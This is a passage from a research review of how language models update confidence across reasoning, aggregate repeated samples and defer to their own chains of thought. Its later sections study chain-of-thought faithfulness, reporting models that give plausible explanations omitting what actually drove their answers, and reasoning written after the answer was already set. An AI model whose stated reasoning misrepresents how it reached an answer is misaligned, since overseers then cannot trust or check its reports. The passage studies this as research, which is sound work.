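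*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) provides better evidence of growing overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. As its thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a second set of expert classifications, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. The task is unusual because the model estimates other people's confidence, not the chance that its own answer is right. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also reports that extra reasoning doesn't always improve the beliefs that models give when asked.

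### When confidence improves

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, asking each model to place its confidence in one of ten bands. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published tables give identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, probably because of a copying error. Leaving one of them out gives 27 of 30, which still supports the conclusion.

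They also cut chains of thought at every tenth of their length and had the model give an answer and a confidence level at each cut. They used factual questions because accuracy on them changes little with reasoning, so better calibration can't just be a side effect of better answers. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on one set of questions they were best calibrated before they had done any reasoning.

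In one reasoning chain, the model had the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where the chain was cut. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. To test whether considering alternatives like this matters, Yoon and colleagues had another language model edit the chains of a 32-billion-parameter model, then asked the original model for its confidence again. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the calibration error was 0.042 with the full chain and 0.150 with no chain. With the alternatives and backtracking removed, leaving only the steps that supported the answer, the error was 0.161, no better than with no chain.

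Removing only the hedges, such as "I think" and "maybe", raised the error to 0.109 but made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Removing the passage where the model assessed its own confidence made little difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from thinking about the question.

This result is the closest thing to evidence that early beliefs are sometimes the faulty ones. If a model's confidence is reliably worse before it reasons, someone who knows the direction of the error can predict the revision, but the model should still adopt the later estimate. Yoon and colleagues don't report a Martingale Score, however, so we can't tell from their chains whether the early confidence was too low or too high.

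When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to make the models continue, calibration didn't clearly improve further. Longer reasoning also doesn't seem to raise confidence. Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning chains went with lower confidence, presumably because harder questions need more text, and *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between changes in length and changes in confidence.

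Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. Reasoning tends to make answer probability less reliable, for the reason Welch and colleagues give, while stated confidence improves on some tasks and gets worse on others. A predictable rise in answer probability is therefore weak evidence that a model has become entrenched in a way that would affect its decisions.

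### Reacting to new evidence

Models may treat outside evidence differently from their own reasoning. Akke and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated laboratory problems, such as finding the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results. A judge read the model's reasoning from each round and estimated the probability the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

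Here the corrected Martingale Score was negative. The models tended to retreat from their current beliefs, which Akke and colleagues interpret as overreaction to new data. This held whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave only their properties, or disguised the problem as a choice among unrelated everyday words. The researchers found the same pattern when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, without using the judge.

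A second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a yes-or-no claim with credence p, uncertainty is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², and movement is the sum of the squared changes in p and 1 − p. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 produces 0.32 of movement and reduces uncertainty by 0.32. Going back to 0.5 brings total movement to 0.64 and the total reduction to zero. A rational thinker may occasionally reverse like this, but total movement and total reduction should be equal on average. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, even after a correction for noise.

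Overreaction faces the same difficulty as entrenchment, in reverse, because an overconfident first guess would produce a large correction even if the model weighed the results properly. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to claims of which 70% are true, and 0.1 to claims of which 30% are true, perfect learning will produce a score of −0.5. The beliefs that the judge recorded were overconfident, though Akke and colleagues can't tell whether the fault was the model's or the judge's. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones, but this problem makes it the hardest to interpret. Later rounds are better evidence of overreaction because the data had by then replaced most of the first guess, so any excess confidence probably came from reading too much into earlier results.

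Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with advisers had a similar result. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it moved more than twice as far as it should have after opposing advice. We can't yet conclude that models hold their beliefs too firmly when they reason alone and give them up too easily when evidence arrives, because the two Martingale Scores come from different models, tasks and judges, and only Akke and colleagues corrected theirs for noise. A fair comparison would give one model the same argument on the same questions, sometimes as part of its own reasoning and sometimes as a report from outside, and check both sets of revisions against the truth.

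## Do repeated samples from one model count as evidence, and does the model treat them so?

Besides longer reasoning and outside evidence, a model's later opinion can come from a fresh attempt at the same question. Agreement among ten attempts looks like strong confirmation, as agreement among ten witnesses would, but its actual strength depends on whether the attempts tend to go wrong in the same way.

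### What a majority vote estimates

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question and returned the most common final answer, instead of generating a single chain by taking the most probable token at every step. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method relies on their hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do.

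The vote itself only estimates which answer the model gives most often. Suppose we ask the rectangle question without options, and a model gets the right area, 50, in 40% of its runs. In one version of the case, its errors are scattered over six wrong areas, with 10% of runs each. In another, 50% of runs stop at w² and answer 25, and the other 10% give some third area. The chance that the vote is right is roughly:

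| Samples | Errors scattered | Errors clustered on 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | 99% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 14% |

A single run is equally accurate in both versions, but voting almost guarantees the right answer in one and makes it less and less likely in the other. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over K independent samples returns the model's most common answer with a probability of at least

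1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2),

where m is the number of different answers and γ is the lead of the most common one over the runner-up. In the clustered version m is 3 and γ is 0.1, so a vote over 1,000 samples returns 25 at least 98.6% of the time.

The most common answer can also depend on the temperature. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that higher temperatures made single answers less accurate but made the vote more accurate when there were enough samples.

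In self-consistency, each run has only the question in its context, and a program outside the model counts the answers. When the program returns 25, the runs that answered 50 remain unchanged. The method lets a person defer to the model's typical answer without the model itself deferring to it.

### Ten samples or one witness?

Suppose a model is right on 60% of two-option questions, and ten samples on one question all agree. If its errors were independent across samples, the odds that the shared answer is right would be (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. But if the model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, its average accuracy is the same, and ten matching samples leave the probability at 60%, the same as after one sample.

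Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement among a model's samples predicts correctness, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's 50 samples agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often, and when its prompt asked for a chain of thought, its high-agreement answers were wrong only 28% of the time. Across all models and tests, agreement predicted correctness only weakly. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't log the exact model versions, but in a smaller rerun with fixed versions, gpt-4.1 was again more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini and no more accurate.

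In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, whether reasoning was on or off. Althoubi finds that two effects of reasoning roughly cancel. Reasoning makes independent wrong answers more alike, so when the model is usually wrong on a problem, a right minority is less likely to win the vote. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

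Two studies tried to improve on a majority vote and found at most a small gain. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none clearly beat the plain vote. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) took 128 samples per question from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and split them into 16 groups of eight. They then moved some of the weight of groups that disagreed internally to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. Even a perfect choice among the 16 groups' answers would have reached only 44.7%, because on most of the questions that the vote got wrong, no group had picked the right answer.

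### When a fresh start repeats the error

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, argue that extra computation from one model isn't independent evidence, whether it comes from more samples, longer reasoning or self-evaluation. For questions on which a vote over 20 samples failed, they measured the share of wrong samples that gave the most common wrong answer. This share was higher than an even split over the wrong options would produce, and on many questions it was 100%. It was also higher in larger models and in reasoning models.

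An even split among the wrong options is too low a baseline for measuring clustering. If 20 wrong samples fell at random on three wrong options, the most common option would get about 44% of them on average, not 33%. Selecting questions where the vote failed also favours clustering, because a wrong answer had to win. But these two effects cannot explain why all the wrong samples gave the same answer on so many questions, and Althoubi's measure, which has neither problem, also shows strong clustering.

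Shen and Yao then asked models for a direct answer and for an answer after full reasoning. The table shows how often a model with a wrong direct answer gave the same wrong answer after reasoning:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions in 14 fields) | 26.2% | 32.4% |
| DetectBench (finding implicit clues in a text) | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about short narratives) | 61.9% | 58.7% |

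They call this "initial-answer persistence bias". The persistence is real, but "bias" suggests that the direct answer influenced the reasoning. A model whose wrong answers to a question tend to be the same will often repeat one without any such influence.

Shen and Yao didn't run the control needed to test for anchoring, which is to have the model repeat the full reasoning in fresh sessions, without the direct answer, and count how often it makes the same mistake.

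The published figures allow a rough version of this comparison. They imply that Qwen3-8B's direct answer was wrong on 183 of 350 MMLU-Pro questions, and that the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning on 48 of them. With full reasoning, it got 100 of the 350 wrong. If nearly all of those 100 also had wrong direct answers, the direct and reasoned answers matched about half the time when both were wrong. In Althoubi's data, independent wrong answers from the same model on MMLU-Pro matched 60% of the time with reasoning off and 75% with it on. So Shen and Yao's rate looks no higher than fresh runs would produce. It would exceed 60% only if at least 20 of the 167 right direct answers had become wrong after reasoning. The two studies used different samples of questions, and Althoubi didn't compare a direct answer with a reasoned one, so this comparison can't rule out some anchoring.

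Even the proper control would miss one kind of influence. Hiding the direct answer removes the text, but the inclination that produced it remains in the model's weights. Dang and colleagues showed that such an inclination can affect how long a model reasons without appearing in the chain of thought. If it also steers the reasoning towards the same mistake, fresh runs will repeat that mistake, and the control won't distinguish this from ordinary agreement.

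### Choosing between its own early and final answers

In their third experiment, Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B choose between two of its own answers. They recorded its answer at a confident point partway through its reasoning, let it finish, and kept the questions where the final answer differed. They then showed it both answers in balanced order, without saying which was which, and asked it to choose. It chose the final answer in 97.7% of cases on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro.

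To judge whether this was appropriate, we need the cases where exactly one candidate was right. The reported percentages correspond to 34 such cases on MuSR and 41 on MMLU-Pro:

| Who or what chooses | Right on MuSR, out of 34 | Right on MMLU-Pro, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the early answer | 18 | 15 |
| Always the final answer | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 26 |
| Three other models, by majority | 16 | 30 |

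Preferring the final answer is sensible on MMLU-Pro, where it was right in 63% of these cases, but on MuSR it was right slightly less often than the early answer. The model preferred the final answer on both, and did no better than a rule that always takes it. When the early answer was right, the model chose it in none of 18 cases on MuSR and one of 15 on MMLU-Pro. When the model chose wrongly, the probability it gave its answer averaged 100.0% after rounding, although its record justified a credence of about 0.44 on MuSR and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro.

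These numbers are small, but they come close to testing deference directly, and they show the model deferring too readily. The model produced both candidate answers, so it probably doesn't favour the final one for being its own. Other models had the same preference. When three of them read the full reasoning behind each candidate and voted, they chose the final answer in over 90% of all disagreements. When they instead read summaries of about equal length, written by Qwen3-8B, they chose it in only 69.8% of cases on MuSR and 61.7% on MMLU-Pro. So the reviewers seem to prefer the longer or more finished argument. That cue has some value, because on MMLU-Pro their accuracy fell from 73.2% to 65.0% when they had only the summaries.

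### Asking models that haven't seen the candidates

Shen and Yao's remedy is to consult different models when the early and final answers disagree, which happened on about 17% of questions. Three models solve the question without seeing either answer or one another's work. If at least two agree on a third answer, the system returns it. Otherwise it returns the early or final answer, whichever more of them support.

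The argument for this uses a quantity they call the truth margin. Let p be the average accuracy of the voters and κ the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. Then

truth margin = p − κ(1 − p).

For the rectangle, p is 0.4. With scattered errors, κ is 1/6 and the margin is 0.3, and with clustered errors, κ is 5/6 and the margin is −0.1. Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't change any of these values. But suppose we add a second model that is also right 40% of the time and gives a different wrong answer, say 100 instead of 25, in half of its runs. If each model supplies half the samples, the right answer, 50, now wins with 40% of the votes even though neither model has improved, because 25 and 100 get only 25% each.

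Across seven tests, the method raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 74.95% for Qwen3-8B and from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3-4B, using about 2.6 times as many tokens as a single chain. When three fresh runs of Qwen3-8B replaced the three outside models, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 54% to 19% on one test of multi-step questions and from 55% to 25% on another, but by only 5 points on MuSR.

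But the outside models included DeepSeek-v4-Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so some of this gain may have come from consulting better models rather than different ones. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, separate the two more carefully. They took a vote over 16 samples on each of 150 competition problems, then let eight further responses from helper models overrule it if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Helpers that were more accurate than the original model corrected up to 9 wrong votes per 100 cases. Less accurate helpers did more harm than good unless at least seven of the eight responses agreed, and even then any benefit was uncertain. No combination clearly beat using the stronger model alone, even when that model had only eight samples.

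Eight further responses from the same model almost never overturned its vote, and never did when at least seven had to agree. Choosing better among the original samples could have corrected at most 43% of the wrong votes, because the right answer didn't appear in the other sets. But when the same model wrote programs, which were then run, and six of eight results had to agree, the results corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no right ones. A model can therefore supply useful new evidence against its own vote if it uses a different method, especially one in which a computer does the calculating.

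Different models can also share mistakes. Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than by chance, at least in the smaller versions. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, though probably stronger than agreement between two runs of one model.

### When the model reads its own samples

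In the methods discussed so far, a program counts the answers. Another option is to put the samples in the model's context and ask it for a final answer, so that the model can defer to them.

In an early test, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024, *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*) sampled four answers to each question from GPT-3.5, had the model criticize each one, and then showed it all the answers and criticisms. This improved its answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. Without the criticisms, the model mostly followed the majority of its samples and scored 80.8%. The criticisms made it depart from the majority more often, which lowered accuracy when the majority was right.

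These experiments can't show whether the samples helped, because the model also gets another chance to solve the problem. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) adds the necessary comparison. Qwen3-4B-Instruct either read four of its own solutions to a competition problem and then answered, or solved the problem again without them. Each solution it read ended at its first answer.

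| Right solutions among the four | After reading them | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When only one of the four sampled solutions was right, the model answered correctly far more often than a vote among them did, so it wasn't just counting answers. However, its lead over a fresh attempt wasn't statistically significant. When two or more were right, reading the samples helped a great deal, but a vote did at least as well with no extra computation. When all four were wrong, the model would have done better without seeing them.

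This last row comes close to the control missing from Shen and Yao's work. When the model had read four wrong solutions to an AIME 2025 problem and answered wrongly, its answer matched one of those solutions 84.5% of the time. When it hadn't read them, its wrong answers still matched 37.1% of the time. On a second contest, the figures were 89.2% and 50.6%. The model therefore often gives the same wrong answers without seeing them, but seeing them makes matches much more common. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, which took the first answer in a reply and could have picked up one that the model was only discussing. The loss of accuracy remained in a new set of runs that scored the last answer instead.

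It is less clear whether the model trusted the solutions because they were relevant to the problem. When Farmanfarmaian replaced them with solutions to other problems of similar length, accuracy was 16.4 points lower than on a fresh attempt. In 104 of 192 wrong replies, the answer matched the one in an irrelevant solution. The model also wrote less after reading solutions, averaging 1,737 tokens when all four were wrong, compared with 8,310 on a fresh attempt. A long prompt full of finished solutions may lead it to pick an answer instead of working one out. These results come from one small model that was not trained for the task, and Farmanfarmaian cites trained systems that do gain from combining solutions.

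### Writing one answer after another

A simpler way to make a model respond to its own samples is to have it list them. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to keep answering the same multiple-choice question, one letter per line, with no reasoning between letters. After each letter, they recorded the model's probabilities for the next one. The model gets no new information about the question, so these probabilities should not drift predictably.

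The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, but the settled probabilities were no improvement. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, answers from the plain list were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered the question once. Deferring to the plain list's settled probabilities would therefore have made the model less accurate. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift and returned accuracy to 78%.

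Kim and colleagues also trained models to give early in the list the probabilities they would otherwise give later. This reduced the drift, kept accuracy about the same as for a single answer, and in most cases improved calibration. But the training target is the model's own later output and doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model that answered C to everything with complete certainty would meet it perfectly.

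Even a complete absence of drift wouldn't show that a model gives its own samples the right weight. For example, an urn might start with one red and one blue ball. Each time we draw a ball at random, we put it back and add another of the same colour. The first draw changes the share of red from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, so on average it stays the same, as it does at every later draw. This satisfies the martingale property, yet after many draws the urn may be almost entirely red because a few early draws happened to be red. A model that counted each of its own guesses as a fresh observation could similarly become confident in an answer because of its early guesses, without any drift that an observer could have predicted.

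### Comparing a direct estimate with an average over cases

A model can also break a question into cases, judge each one separately, and average the results. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asks whether this average agrees with the model's direct answer. In one example, a model sees reports from several sources about whether a textile plant will close. One source may be careful or careless, and its past record gives a probability of 0.258 that it is careful. The probability of closure is 0.114 if it is and 0.374 if it isn't, so the direct answer should be

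0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

This has the same form as Ruth's expectation on Thursday, with the two kinds of source replacing the two barometer readings. Unlike the Martingale Score, the test doesn't need a judge to infer beliefs from a chain of reasoning. Potash asked for each probability in a separate session so no answer could influence another.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from their mean by only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by only 1.9. Five other models had larger gaps, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. Models that reasoned for longer weren't more consistent, and when rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers didn't become more consistent either.

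Each question was asked in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps were more likely to persist across wordings, and more samples would only give a more precise estimate of them.

When the two estimates conflict, neither is generally more accurate. Over all the questions, the average over cases was closer to the truth than the direct answer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. When the gap was large, the average was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. A large gap is still a useful warning, because you can detect it without knowing the truth, and the direct answers had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was large as when the estimates agreed.

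## Is the written reasoning what settles the answer?

Deferring to a chain of thought makes sense only if the chain helps determine the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions immediately, gets 60 right, and then writes a convincing argument for every answer. Its accuracy is still 60%. The arguments don't help a reader tell which answers are right, because the 40 wrong answers come with equally convincing ones.

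Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Two papers from 2023 shaped the debate about faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied with the task and the size of the model, and larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on the written reasoning.

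A chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer, or it can have no influence on the answer. The second failure matters more for deference, because a model can't defer to reasoning that doesn't affect its answer.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They made the model answer at that point, trained a probe on its internal activity to predict its final answer letter, and asked a second language model to read the text and name the answer if the first had committed to one. A simple probe that read one token at a time did no better than chance. The probe that worked pooled information from all the tokens so far.

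On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader could name the answer only later. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The table shows how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed along the chain, where 0 means that they rose at the same rate:

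| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap almost vanishes on hard questions for DeepSeek-R1, but about half of it remains for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS writes fewer reasoning steps, which makes its figures noisier.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer and the text doesn't disclose it. The results on easy questions don't fully support that word, because a model that can recall an answer at once will always show a gap between its confidence and its text, even if it then actually evaluates the options. The result also depends on what each model can recall. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on the same easy questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

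When reasoning does change the answer, the change tends to be abrupt. Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the probability the model gave it. They kept only chains where the model was wrong without reasoning and its confidence in the right answer rose by at least 0.5. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Depending on the test, Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that sentence the answer stayed the same, although the model kept hedging and rechecking in its written reasoning.

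To see which part of the chain mattered, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025 and forced an answer again. The answer stayed the same in this share of runs:

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite fair. Altering the earlier part also involved removing everything after it, so the model had no intact text left to work from. When the later part was altered, the model still had the intact earlier part. Altering half the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this text has little or no influence. It seems safer to conclude that the text up to the boundary is usually enough to determine the answer. The sample also leaves out chains that ended on a wrong answer, so it can't show what the later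 text did in those.

The two studies seem to disagree about phrases such as "Wait". Scalena and colleagues find them throughout the text after the boundary, where the answer no longer changes. Boppana and colleagues find backtracking and sudden realizations almost exclusively in chains where the probe shows a large shift. But they compared whole chains, and their results were inconsistent on whether the phrase and the shift occurred at the same point. A "Wait" may be a decent sign that the model was unsure at some stage of the chain but a poor sign that it is changing its mind at that point.

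### Answers formed before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, look for the answer before the chain has begun. They gave five small models without reasoning training four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they trained a probe on the internal activity at that colon to predict the answer the model would eventually give. A score of 1 means that the probe ranks every eventual "yes" above every eventual "no", and 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 2 9B the results were:

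| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worse the more the reasoning helped, as one would expect if the model works out the harder answers as it writes.

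These probes detect more than the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B got 77% of the anachronism questions right with reasoning, and the probe predicted its answers with a score of 0.997. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have scored around 0.8, so this one must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes.

Predicting the answer from the early state doesn't show that the state causes it. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found, towards "yes" or "no", while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. This often flipped originally correct answers, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions. In a model with reasoning training, neither kind of push flipped many answers.

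The flipped answers came with two kinds of bad reasoning. In some, the model invented a premise. For example, it wrote in one chain that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and drew the conclusion that followed. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

The steering experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model formed its answer in advance. The steering continued at every token of the chain, so it acted during the reasoning as well as before it. In the Messi case, the written reasoning may well have contributed to the wrong answer, since calling Messi a basketball player supports that answer. An experiment that steered the model only before the first word of the chain would better separate the effect of its earlier state from that of the written reasoning.

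More direct evidence comes from replacing the chain with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models could mostly reach the same answers without their chains. But replacing the chain with a misleading one changed more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms, even though reasoning helped least on that task. So a model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it when the written reasoning supports a different one.

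### What the probe may be reading

When a chain of thought weighs several candidate answers, it names them, and just before the model writes a name, its internal activity must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe could detect that information and appear to have found a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tests for this by training two probes at the same position, one to predict the candidate the model is about to mention and the other to predict its final answer.

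Their main test uses artificial puzzles with several candidate answers each. They examined the token just before a chain first named a wrong candidate, in chains that hadn't yet named the right one but ended correctly. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe predicting which candidate the chain would mention next was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe predicting the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. The probe for it was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

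A probe that finds nothing may be too weak. Han and colleagues checked this by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the model's internal activity, and the probe detected it at a tenth of full strength. The probe could still have missed an answer that the model represents in another form.

The researchers also replaced the model's internal state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then wrote the second candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The experiment was exploratory, but it illustrates how changing the internal state can change the next word without changing the final answer.

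On ordinary multiple-choice questions they found the reverse. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, a probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used beat its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final letter and by 23 for the next letter mentioned. Even before the chain had mentioned any letter, the lead for the final answer was 40 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%. The model, task, type of probe and positions all differ from those in the puzzle experiment. Nobody knows which difference reversed the result, because an attempt to vary them separately failed when some probes didn't train properly.

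The early signal on easy multiple-choice questions therefore seems to be real, but calling it a decision requires more evidence. Suppose a model's reasoning leaves its first leaning unchanged on 90% of questions and overturns it on the other 10%. A perfect probe of the leaning would predict the final answer 90% of the time, even though the model defers to its reasoning whenever the two conflict. Testing whether the model has already decided would require giving it reasoning that points to a different answer and checking whether it follows that reasoning.

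### The last line

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) does something close to this with school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Two experiments seem to support opposite conclusions.

In one experiment, Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own solutions, and Garcia stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. Its accuracy was 1.5% with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished. After the first step, it could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7-billion-parameter version only 4.1%, so the models clearly need their steps on these problems.

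In the other, the models read a finished solution and gave an answer. Garcia left all the steps correct but changed the last sentence to state a wrong answer. For the rectangle question, the model would read a derivation of w = 5 and length 10, followed by "The answer is 25." Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer from the last line 63% of the time. In a related test with that line removed, it got 58% of problems right from the steps alone, so it was often able to do the calculation it ignored when the wrong answer was there.

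Garcia also varied the steps and the last line independently. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was:

| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps costs 5 points when the last line is right. Changing the last line costs 60 when the steps are right.

Both results can hold because writing a solution and reading one are different tasks. While the model is writing, the answer isn't in its input, and each step supplies something the next one needs. Once the solution is complete, the model can most easily get the answer from the sentence that states it. This shortcut normally does no harm, since the last line came from the steps above it, but it fails when an experimenter has made the two disagree.

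The position of an answer matters as well as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last step to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time, compared with 59% before. It made little difference who wrote the solution. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time after steps it had written itself, which fits Ni's finding that a worked answer has much the same influence whoever seems to have written it.

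Larger models follow the wrong line less often. Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. The size of the effect also depends on the wording. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the plain version 59% of the time, but followed the wrong answer in every case when the last line was more emphatic and the scoring rule ignored minus signs.

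These results undermine a common way of testing faithfulness, in which researchers corrupt one part of a chain at a time and assume the real reasoning happens where corruption lowers accuracy most. In Garcia's test of Qwen 2.5-3B, most of the apparent importance of the final steps came from the sentence stating the answer, which contained no reasoning. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, but only from 96% to 92% when that sentence was removed first.

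The models in this experiment also could not continue reasoning. The small reasoning model accepted a planted false correction when forced to answer at once, but mostly rejected it when allowed to finish reasoning.

### Right answers after bad reasoning

In the reverse case, the reasoning reaches a wrong conclusion and the model gives the right answer anyway. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* produced many such cases by starting a model's thinking with a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and letting the model continue. In one example, the thinking ended with the answer $20, but the reply gave the correct answer, $18.

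In three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, this happened on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and 41% to 59% of MATH-500 problems. On GSM8K, the models corrected the error within their thinking less than 6% of the time. By contrast, Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases, and silently in 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

The paper attributes the silent corrections to a hidden ability to detect errors. Its evidence includes a direction in the models' internal activity that separates these runs from ordinary ones. Shifting a model's activity along that direction makes it better at finding mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the models ignored their thinking and solved the problem again in the reply. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question and, in a separate test, by making the reply begin "Based on my thinking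 above". The silent corrections persisted in both tests. But a corrupted chain of reasoning usually still contains most of the problem's figures, so hiding the question may not prevent the model from solving it again.

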